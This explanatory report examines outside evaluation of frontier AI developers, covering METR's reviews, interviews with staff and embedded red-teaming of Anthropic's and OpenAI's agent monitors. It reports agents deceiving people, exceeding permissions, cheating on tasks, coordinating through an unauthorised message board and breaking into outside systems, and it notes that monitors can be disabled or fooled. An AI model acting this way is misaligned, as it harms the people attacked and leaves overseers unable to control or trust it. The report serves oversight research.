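METR did not review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons because it lacks expertise in them. SecureBio has piloted a review of that subject for a more recent Anthropic risk report. In such a review, the reviewer sees the non-public data behind the company's decision, asks follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion. The practice is not yet routine. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Much of that judgment depended on the opinions of a small number of experts, but Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of it when it released the model.

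Anthropic also asked a copy of its own model, Mythos 5, to review a risk report and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was broader access than METR describes having for its document reviews. Such a review might help find mistakes, but it can't replace an external evaluator because the reviewer is a product of the company under review.

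### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR tried a different approach. It picked a threat, collected evidence from several companies and wrote its own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running inside a developer without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The process worked as follows:

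1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought.
2. Each company answered questions about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its progress was. METR used a questionnaire for part of this.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.
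5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and was not tied to the release of any model. This let METR look at how companies were using models that the public had not seen.

METR organised its findings into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, they could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR did not know of any agent taking extreme actions to gain long-term power.

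On opportunity, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Part of the evidence came from a three-week exercise inside Anthropic. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

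METR thought monitoring the agents' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had made an honest mistake about a closely related point months earlier. METR also had other evidence, including its own tests of how well models performed without written reasoning and experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, so a wrong statement from one company would have weakened the finding but not necessarily overturned it.

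The companies could also have non-public information about themselves removed or made anonymous. METR noted this explicitly only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that this was a subjective judgment, and that interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note.

METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR still stood by its conclusions. Each omission is defensible on its own, but they all favour the companies, and readers can't learn from the public report which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

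### What readers miss when a company leaves silently

METR also let each participating company leave an assessment for any reason, without the withdrawal being made public, until the company approved the release of non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to stay.

In a hypothetical assessment, ten companies join, and three of them have a serious safety problem. Two of those three leave without anyone outside knowing. The evaluator publishes accurate findings about the remaining eight, one of which has a serious problem. Readers see a rate of 12.5%, when the rate among the companies that joined was 30%.

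This is a selection effect, and knowing how many companies had left would help readers allow for it, even without names. If readers knew that two of the original ten had left, they could work out that between one and three of the ten had a serious problem, because neither, one or both of the missing companies might have had one.

There is still a reasonable case for allowing silent exits. If the two companies would otherwise have refused to join, readers would still see one in eight, the evaluator would have learned nothing about the other two, and those companies would have missed a private report that might have helped them fix the problem. But if they would have stayed to avoid a public withdrawal, the silent exit hid two serious problems from readers. Nobody yet has much evidence about which is more common.

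The public report on METR's pilot names four participants. Under these terms, a fifth company could have joined and left without readers knowing, though this is not evidence that one did.

### Questionnaires from outsiders

An organisation can send a company questions without special access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, does this for its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts evaluates companies' safety efforts. For the winter 2025 edition, the institute sent Anthropic a form inviting it to provide additional information about its practices and policies for managing risks from advanced AI. The form had 34 questions, most of them multiple choice (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

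This kind of survey is useful for comparing companies, which METR deliberately did not do in its pilot. Multiple-choice questions make the answers easier to compare. A company also has no obvious way to stop the exercise, because the form supplements other information and the panel could still evaluate a company that didn't reply.

Evaluators learn little from multiple-choice answers about how a practice works. Suppose companies have to tick "yes" or "no" on a form to show whether they monitor their internal agents. A company that monitors almost all of them and a company running a small trial could both honestly tick "yes". An evaluator with METR's access could ask each company what share of its agents it monitors. A panel with only the completed form would have to rely on published information or guess.

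Companies also choose whether to answer, which can create another selection effect. A company might stay silent for legal or commercial reasons, so a blank answer isn't proof of a bad practice. Reporting non-answers separately from negative ones is safest, and would also have avoided the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate omissions

The errors METR found in Anthropic's answers looked like honest mistakes. Anthropic investigated the chain-of-thought answer when asked, and it was Anthropic that told METR about the missing survey response. A company deliberately hiding something would be much harder to catch, because the people answering follow-up questions would have a reason to keep their story consistent. The table compares how well different checks work against each problem.

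| Check | Honest mistake | Deliberate omission |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how the company knows an answer is true | Works well, because someone has to go and look | Works poorly if the company prepares its answers carefully |
| Getting the original data as well as the summary | Exposes counting errors and unclear questions | Works only if the company hands over all the data |
| Letting employees read the company's answers | Someone with better knowledge can correct them | Works only if someone is willing to contradict the employer |
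| Interviewing staff who haven't seen the answers | Reveals different understandings of the same practice | May reveal contradictions, if the evaluator reaches the right people |
| Marking redactions where they occur | Little help | Shows that something is missing, but not what a company left out from the start |
| Testing the model independently | Can contradict a mistaken claim about the model | Can do the same, but reveals little about company practices |

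METR tried several of these with Anthropic. It asked the company to make the checklist accessible to employees, so that they could read what their employer had said. The checklist also included a request for Anthropic to confirm that METR had received all the information researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. Such a confirmation can't detect an omission, but it makes one riskier for the company, because keeping quiet about an important fact then involves making a false statement rather than merely failing to volunteer the fact.

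Better checks are increasingly needed because model tests are becoming harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on its tasks. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust, and it also drew on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to judge the model's capabilities. OpenAI also updated its answers to key parts of the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire.

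OpenAI disclosed incidents in which the model misbehaved during internal use. METR found this reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked and that the company was willing to report what it found. If OpenAI reported far fewer incidents for a future model, that model could be safer or better at evading the monitors, or the company could have become less forthcoming. METR said that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

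## Staff interviews arranged by the developer

An evaluator who doubts a company's written answers can interview the people who do the work. OpenAI, whose terms for such interviews are the best known, arranges them by selecting, approving or making available the staff. These interviews can still reveal things that no document contains, but the company has a say at almost every stage, and its employees have their own reasons to be careful.

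### What interviews add to documents

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers how an outside reviewer could check whether a company follows its own safety framework, the policy that sets out how it manages severe risks. It suggests interviewing people at several levels. Senior executives can explain who is responsible for a decision, and the person in charge of a process can explain how it is supposed to run. The staff who carry it out can describe what happens on an ordinary working day, which may differ from the written procedure. An evaluator interested in safety practice most needs to hear from those staff, but a company will often find it more natural to offer an executive.

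Much of what these staff know isn't written down. An engineer may know which alerts everyone ignores, or that a weekly check happens only because one colleague remembers to run it. The company's records would show a check every week, but not that it would stop if that colleague left.

Staff can also explain which of several safeguards they rely on most. An Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the "main way we've defended against reward hacks", according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. In a reward hack, a model exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A company document might list several defences without indicating which is most important. Still, the employee's answer was one person's view, and a colleague might have named a different defence.

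Interviews are particularly good for uncovering disagreement among staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest asking alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as their developers intend, whether current techniques will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. Suppose only six out of ten researchers expect the techniques to hold for six months. The company's published safety case would probably give a single official position, and readers wouldn't learn that the other four disagreed.

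Asking an employee for a demonstration often helps evaluators find differences between written and actual procedure. In this demonstration, which reviewers call a walkthrough, the employee takes a real case from start to finish while the reviewer records each step and who was responsible for it. If the written procedure has six steps and the employee performs four, the evaluator can ask about the other two on the spot. Evaluators can also sit in on a meeting to see whether the people who are supposed to approve a model's internal use actually discuss the risks.

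Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems that they haven't raised with senior management. Homewood and colleagues, citing earlier research, count this as a benefit of outside reviews. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list it among the drawbacks, because the company has less control over what evaluators learn. Both are right, which helps explain why a developer might want an evaluation and still want to choose who takes part in it.

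Interviews are a poor way to measure how often something happens. An employee who says the team "almost always" reviews an alert could mean 80% of the time or 99%. An evaluator needs records to measure the rate, and interviews mostly help the evaluator decide which records to ask for.

Interviews can also help after something has gone wrong. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviewing employees as well as studying transcripts and training conditions, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

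### An interview from request to report

The following interview is invented, but several of its conditions resemble those of real engagements.

A company requires a second engineer to review every request to give an internal AI agent wider permissions, such as access to a new database. When a deadline is close, engineers approve each other's requests without reading them. An evaluator wants to find out whether the reviews work.

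The evaluator asks the liaison, an employee who coordinates the assessment, for an interview and explains its topic, so the company learns what the evaluator is investigating. If the interview takes place two weeks later, a team that had not been properly reviewing the requests it handles has time to start, and its members can truthfully describe a careful process that began ten days earlier. Asking about a specific past month reduces this problem, but an unscheduled conversation would avoid it.

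The liaison offers an interview with the manager who wrote the procedure for handling requests. She is a sensible choice if the evaluator wants to understand the rules. She believes that the engineers read the requests, but she hasn't handled one herself for a year.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements give the company this kind of choice. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo Research can speak with, and that Transluce can speak only with researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. This is useful if the evaluator already knows whom to ask for, but asking for a particular engineer may suggest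 to the company that somebody recommended that engineer.

It is even harder for an employee to initiate contact. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. This lets OpenAI keep track of who is sharing confidential information, but it also means that an employee can't raise a concern through Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

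In the invented case, the evaluator asks again and gets an interview with an engineer. Before the interview, the company's lawyers brief the engineer on what he may discuss. A briefing can help, since an employee who doesn't know what his confidentiality agreement covers may refuse to talk about anything interesting. Homewood and colleagues recommend that management tell staff exactly what their legal obligations are and what they should share. But the lawyers also tell this engineer to answer only the question asked and not to speculate. He would have mentioned the deadline problem if invited to talk about his week, but now he'll mention it only if the evaluator thinks to ask about deadlines. The evaluator could ask for a copy of any written briefing, though the company might withhold it as legal advice.

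A liaison from the developer might sit in on an interview to help with technical terms and stop the engineer from revealing trade secrets. If the evaluator asks whether people read every request, the engineer might glance at the liaison and say that the team takes reviews seriously. In the summer of 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research had company escorts while they examined OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had access to some technical staff. Escorts don't necessarily sit in on every conversation, so this isn't evidence that anyone supervised the researchers' interviews.

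In the summer review at OpenAI, the researchers took notes on company devices that never left the building. This protects trade secrets, but if the company can read the notes, staff may not believe a promise of confidentiality. To protect the company, Charnock, Williams and colleagues also mention having lawyers review the notes or having a third party hold them in escrow. Escrow seems better for the interviewee, provided the company can't open the file. Evaluators also have a legal reason to write down less, since a court can order them to hand over their records. But short notes may leave out a hesitation or a word like "usually" that changed what an answer meant.

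Near the end of an interview, an engineer might relax and say, "When we're rushing, we mostly just approve each other's requests." The evaluator wants to quote this, but the company objects that the remark is informal and could mislead readers. It proposes "Staff can use an expedited approval process when necessary." That sentence is arguably true, but readers will think that rushed requests get a faster review, when staff mostly approve them without reviewing them.

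No one in this example lied outright, and the company had legitimate reasons for most of what it did. An evaluator can partly make up for the losses by publishing the conditions of the interview, including who chose the interviewee and who was in the room, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a reassuring answer.

### Why staff hold back

Removing the liaison from the room would help, but employees can still censor themselves in private. Homewood and colleagues group employees' reasons for withholding or altering information into psychological, organisational and legal ones.

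Employees may stay silent for psychological reasons, such as fear of retaliation from colleagues or managers. They may also think that speaking up won't change anything. This can silence even people who aren't afraid, because a small risk or a wasted afternoon can seem too much if the company will ignore the result.

One organisational reason for staff to withhold information is money, since people want to keep a well-paid job. A company's culture can also produce a "code of silence", in which staff agree, openly or tacitly, not to discuss breaches of the rules. Homewood and colleagues cite a study finding that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. They think this matters especially at frontier AI companies if a model's release or a rise in the company's market value is a shared reward. An employee with shares could lose money because of a finding about someone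 else's team.

If a review shows that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, the findings could help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. Employees may worry about creating that evidence, and those with confidentiality agreements may also worry about breaching them.

Homewood and colleagues don't estimate how common any of these reasons are at AI companies, so their classification doesn't show that most staff are hiding something. It is useful mainly because each reason needs a different remedy. Anonymity helps an employee who fears retaliation but not one who thinks the evaluator has no influence. That employee might talk if the company had published what it changed after the last review. Clear permission to speak helps staff bound by confidentiality agreements, but it won't remove a financial interest in a successful launch. Homewood and colleagues also suggest whistleblower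 protections, as well as bonuses and penalties tied to compliance. The bonuses could make staff less candid in interviews, since they would be paid more if the evaluator thought they were following the rules.

How a developer treats people who speak can also affect what other staff say in interviews. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration. The newsletter thezvi argued that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from speaking.

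Evaluators can also change the behaviour they observe. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to "untraceable channels" if reviewers examine their communications, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues raise the same concern about evaluators' presence in general. For example, an engineer who would normally post "I don't think this monitor works" in a team's Slack channel might say it over lunch instead if she knows an evaluator can read the channel. The evaluator would then miss the comment, and so would colleagues who might have fixed the monitor. Neither paper reports a case of this at an AI company. Reading messages and interviewing staff at least have different weaknesses, since an employee who won't put a doubt in writing may say it in private.

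### How likely twelve interviews are to uncover a problem

A hypothetical company has 500 employees, and 20 of them (4%) know that a safety monitor hasn't worked for a month. An evaluator picks twelve employees at random. The chance that at least one of them knows about the monitor is

1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 39%.

If only half of those who know would mention it, the evaluator is effectively looking for 2% of the staff, and the chance of hearing about the problem falls to

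1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%.

The evaluator would therefore have an almost 80% chance of missing a problem that 20 people know about, even with a random sample and no interference from the company. Raising the chance of finding it to 95% would take about 130 interviews, more than a quarter of the workforce.

Twelve uneventful interviews therefore aren't very reassuring. If the evaluator initially thought there was a 30% chance of a problem like this, hearing no mention of it should lower that estimate only to about 25%.

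Now suppose that all 20 people who know work in the same team of 25, and that the company draws up the list of possible interviewees. It leaves this team out because a launch is coming up and everyone is busy, and it may not realize that it is hiding anything. The chance of hearing about the monitor is now zero, however many interviews the evaluator conducts. If one person outside the team also knew and was willing to talk, the chance with twelve interviews would be about 2.5%.

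The evaluator would do far better to insist on talking to the team that runs the monitor. If ten members of that team know about the problem and would speak about it, interviewing three members at random gives about an 80% chance of hearing about it. Three interviews with that team are much more likely to reveal the problem than twelve spread across the company. But the evaluator has to know which team to ask for, so it makes sense to choose some interviewees from high-risk teams and others at random from the whole staff.

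These figures assume that each employee decides independently whether to speak, which isn't true if the team has a code of silence. If there is a 50% chance that the whole team will be open and a 50% chance that nobody will, the evaluator's chance of success stays at about 50%, even if they interview all 25 members. Another interview in the same team then adds almost nothing, and the evaluator should look at the monitor's logs or find someone who used to work there.

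### METR's proposal and Apollo's attestation rule

On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to CNA. It also asked for timely publication of assessments and for openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would keep the developer's liaison out of the room, but the developer could still choose who is interviewed and restrict what the evaluator publishes. Openness about these limits is important because readers should at least be able to find out if a developer insisted on choosing the interviewees.

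The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic was encouraging its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. This should help employees who are unsure whether they are allowed to talk. It helps less with fear of retaliation, because people also keep some things from their colleagues.

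OpenAI took a more formal approach with Apollo Research. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

For example, Apollo is assessing the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an internal agent once tried to switch off a monitor. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in a formal statement, or look for the attempt in the records it has access to. If OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account. It can say only that OpenAI declined to provide a formal statement and that this makes Apollo's conclusion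 less certain.

Such a rule makes sense because employees make mistakes and repeat things they heard from someone else. Anthropic said that some of the staff who gave worrying answers in its survey about Opus 4.6 had been thinking of a different threshold. An evaluator who had published those answers as findings would have misled readers. Asking for an attestation forces somebody at the company to check the facts, and makes the company responsible if the statement is false.

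The rule also protects confidential information. Anthropic argues in general terms that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An employee chatting with an evaluator may not notice that a harmless-sounding detail reveals how the company trains its models. If the company can check for such details before publication, its staff can talk more freely. The rule could protect the employee too, because a finding reported as an attested fact or as something from the logs needn't be traceable to a conversation.

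But asking for the attestation may expose the employee. If OpenAI approved five people for interviews and only two of them work with the agent in question, it can easily guess who talked. The employee then has to trust the company's managers not to retaliate, which a confidential interview is meant to make unnecessary. Apollo could wait and ask for several attestations at once, including some on subjects it learned about from documents, but an unusual enough fact would still reveal who had disclosed it.

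Independent proof, the alternative, also depends on the developer, because OpenAI controls most of the records Apollo would need. A company also can't attest to some of the most useful things its staff know. For example, if four of seven staff members told an evaluator that they think the monitor is useless, that would be strong evidence about a safety practice even if the four turned out to be wrong. OpenAI could hardly attest that the monitor is useless when the other three disagree. It could attest that the four hold this opinion, but only by asking them, which would defeat the purpose of interviewing them privately.

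The right to disclose a refusal is valuable because it keeps OpenAI from suppressing a damaging remark without a trace. But readers can't easily tell whether OpenAI refused because the statement is false, secret, or embarrassing. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received. One refusal out of thirty might well protect a trade secret, while twelve would suggest that the company was blocking a whole subject.

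The three dismissed researchers argued that OpenAI's arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants, according to thezvi. OpenAI has pointed out that no standards exist yet for such assessments. It told Boise State Public Radio that there is a process for getting statements about things assessors learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI had just dismissed the researchers, so they may have personal reasons to be critical, but the terms support part of their argument. If OpenAI refuses an attestation and Apollo has no record to confirm the fact, the engineer's account stays out of the report.

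Less than seven weeks before OpenAI announced the agreements, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked necessary access or their findings had little influence.

The rule works reasonably well for technical facts, such as whether a training run used a particular kind of data, but badly for staff opinions about their employer's safety practices. A better rule for opinions would let the evaluator publish anonymous, combined answers, clearly labelled as unverified. The company could still redact trade secrets and publish a reply.

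OpenAI describes the staff available to Apollo and Transluce as researchers "who can provide context", which suggests that their role is to explain the data. OpenAI may therefore not have designed these conversations to test its practices. Explanations are still useful, because evaluators easily misread unfamiliar data. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had to ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing. But staff available to explain a dataset may not be the right people to ask whether the company follows its own rules.

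### Better interviewing

Several changes would make interviews more informative, though there is little public evidence of anyone using them at a frontier AI developer.

| Practice | What it helps with | Known use at a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator chooses the sample | The company can't leave out a team, even by accident | None reported; OpenAI says assessors can ask for people outside its list |
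| The sample includes junior and dissenting staff | Reveals daily routines and objections that managers may not hear | None reported |
| No managers or company lawyers attend | Makes retaliation less likely | CNA reports METR's proposal; no confirmed case |
| Several people answer the same question | Shows disagreement and individual mistakes | Anthropic surveyed 16 staff, but ran the survey itself |
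| The evaluator compares answers with logs | Shows how often something happens | Partial: METR and Redwood had both staff and records at OpenAI |

To choose whom to interview, an evaluator needs a list of staff with their teams and roles. The developer could reasonably leave out people who work on secret projects unrelated to the evaluation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that a developer grant any additional access an evaluator requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share that reason. Under this rule, the developer could refuse an interview with a particular engineer but would have to explain why, and the evaluator could report how many interviews the developer had refused.

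Junior staff are useful because they often do the repetitive work that a safety procedure depends on. Dissenters are harder to find, and a random sample may contain none. The evaluator can look for objections in design documents and incident reviews, or end every interview by asking, "Who here would disagree with what you've told me?" A dissenter who lost an argument about a monitor may exaggerate its faults, so the evaluator should also talk to whoever won.

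Even if managers stay out of the room, they can guess who made a criticism that appears in the report if the evaluator talked to only three people. It is safer to interview more people than necessary and ask all of them about the sensitive subject. The evaluator should also tell interviewees that it can't guarantee confidentiality, because a court might demand the notes. A garbled survey, which randomly changes some of the recorded answers, might offer more protection to employees who still wouldn't speak under these conditions.

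When several people are asked the same question, they should answer separately, before discussing it with each other. The question should be worded neutrally. Any follow-ups should cover reassuring answers as well as surprising ones, which they did not in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6.

Evaluators learn more from specific questions than from general ones. An employee who is asked "Do you follow the review procedure?" can simply say yes. Asking about the last request the employee approved gets the evaluator a date, a colleague's name and an account of what each of them did. The evaluator can then ask how long the review took and what would have made the employee reject the request. An employee would find it difficult to answer several questions like these misleadingly without deliberately lying, and the evaluator can check the details afterwards.

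The evaluator can then go back to the logs. In the invented example, the engineer said that his team mostly approved requests without reading them when it was in a hurry. Suppose the permission system recorded 200 approvals in the week before a launch, and 180 of them came less than ten seconds after the request. Nobody can review a request to open up a database in ten seconds. The evaluator could cite these figures, which the engineer couldn't have provided, instead of quoting him. Under a rule like Apollo's, it wouldn't need an attestation either, because it would have established the finding independently. But without the interview, it might never have thought to check how long the approvals took.

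## Evaluators working on the developer's premises

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. An evaluator who hears in an interview that a monitor misses things can then test it. In 2026, METR published findings from four engagements of roughly this kind, two at Anthropic and two at OpenAI.

### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitors

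In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout. He found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic and that an evaluator working from outside the company would probably have missed.

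Anthropic has since fixed some of them. METR thought none severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which describes many of the same systems. METR had reviewed that report using documents and written answers, so the exercise let it check part of its earlier work against the real systems.

But Rein looked at only a subset of the systems, and one person's search can't show how many weaknesses remain. Two people searching separately could make a rough estimate. Suppose Ann finds 8 weaknesses, Ben finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Ben found half of the weaknesses Ann found, so it's reasonable to guess that he found half of all the weaknesses, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 14, so about 6 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both will tend to find the easy ones.

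### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI on 29 July 2026, sixteen days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the three investigators had agreed with OpenAI. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test the agents were taking contributed to their behaviour. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July.

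The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they asked questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the model could process. The limits below are in tokens, pieces of text that average roughly three-quarters of a word.

| Visit | What the researchers gained | Limit on AI reading |
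|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in | 40 million tokens a minute |
| 5–6 August | Explanations of how OpenAI had put the data together, and time for more experiments | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | A broader set of 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the earlier one | 400 million |

The researchers ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board the agents had used to communicate. Those entries came to more than 70,000 separate messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The AI analysis used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI.

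The broader set of transcripts was important because OpenAI had chosen the original 285 by searching for signs of a break-in. That method is good at finding attackers but tends to miss agents that read the board and did nothing wrong. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had interacted with the board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

METR then checked how complete the new set was. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, so it estimated that they contained a bit over 90% of the activity.

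This is a good check, and other evaluators could copy it. But it starts from messages on one board, so it can't detect agents that communicated only in other ways. METR found agents sharing files elsewhere, but its scans suggested that this was a small minority of the relevant communication.

The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about how the test would score them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical concerns rarely limited what they did. METR found none that tried to alert a human.

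The researchers couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so nobody could rerun it in a slightly different situation to see whether it would have done something worse. The researchers also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves, though they could ask for more datasets and sometimes got them.

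A fuller investigation would need access to the model's training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changes. Without this access, the researchers at OpenAI couldn't say whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. Both questions were also outside their agreed scope.

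### How OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI released its own technical report in the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR hadn't seen the report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of METR's investigation. The two accounts aren't independent, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation and METR depended on OpenAI's data. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two investigators who had each collected their own records.

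METR's and OpenAI's accounts differ mainly in what they cover. METR established a lot about what the agents did and thought between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's account goes further into its own systems and covers a longer period. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that the investigation started a week before that talk.

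Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite OpenAI as their source of information about gaps in its cyber protections and monitoring. METR's agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of those safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's planned fixes. The public therefore has an outside account of how the agents behaved, but must rely mostly on OpenAI to learn what failed and whether the company has fixed it.

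Some of METR's account also rests on statements by OpenAI. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary. It also attested that no critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July, which was harder to assess because METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

OpenAI's account gives one reason to be more cautious about METR's. OpenAI said that by 19 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster that hosted the message board. The copy METR studied was made on 20 July, so agents could have deleted or edited messages before anyone saved them. METR thinks this is unlikely because it saw no successful deletions and the agents had little motive. But METR had no transcripts from the days when the agents would have been most able to do this.

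### The test of OpenAI's monitors

Rein was meanwhile working at OpenAI on a separate exercise with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks of work, from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to the company's code, internal documentation, and the prompts and settings of its monitors. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

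METR wanted to find out how much agent activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle switch off or get around the monitoring. It found several new vulnerabilities. It also estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents using models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

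The estimate is less precise than it looks, since the unmonitored share could have been 6% or 25%. The monitored share is also only a ceiling on what the monitors could catch. If they flagged 90% of the harmful actions they saw, and harmful actions were spread evenly across the traffic, they would catch between 68% and 85% of the total. They would catch less against an agent that knew where the gaps were.

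The exercise covered the system as it was on 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it. The company later said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI's staff received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary three months after 21 July.

### Later work at Anthropic

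In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later signed an agreement for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic said that METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees would be allowed to share confidential information. As described, these terms are considerably better than the six days and fixed window at OpenAI.

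The inquiry was useful before METR had published anything. Anthropic had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While compiling material for METR in August, it found a batch of transcripts that the scan had missed, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The batch led it to a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic might have found these transcripts eventually, but preparing material for METR gave it a reason to look again.

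The two sides could extend the inquiry if both agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR's list of publications up to 5 November included no report on the inquiry.

METR published another investigation that day, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had said its models hadn't reached its early warning threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years' progress in one. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company examining that claim, with access to internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models and interviews with the people who build them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

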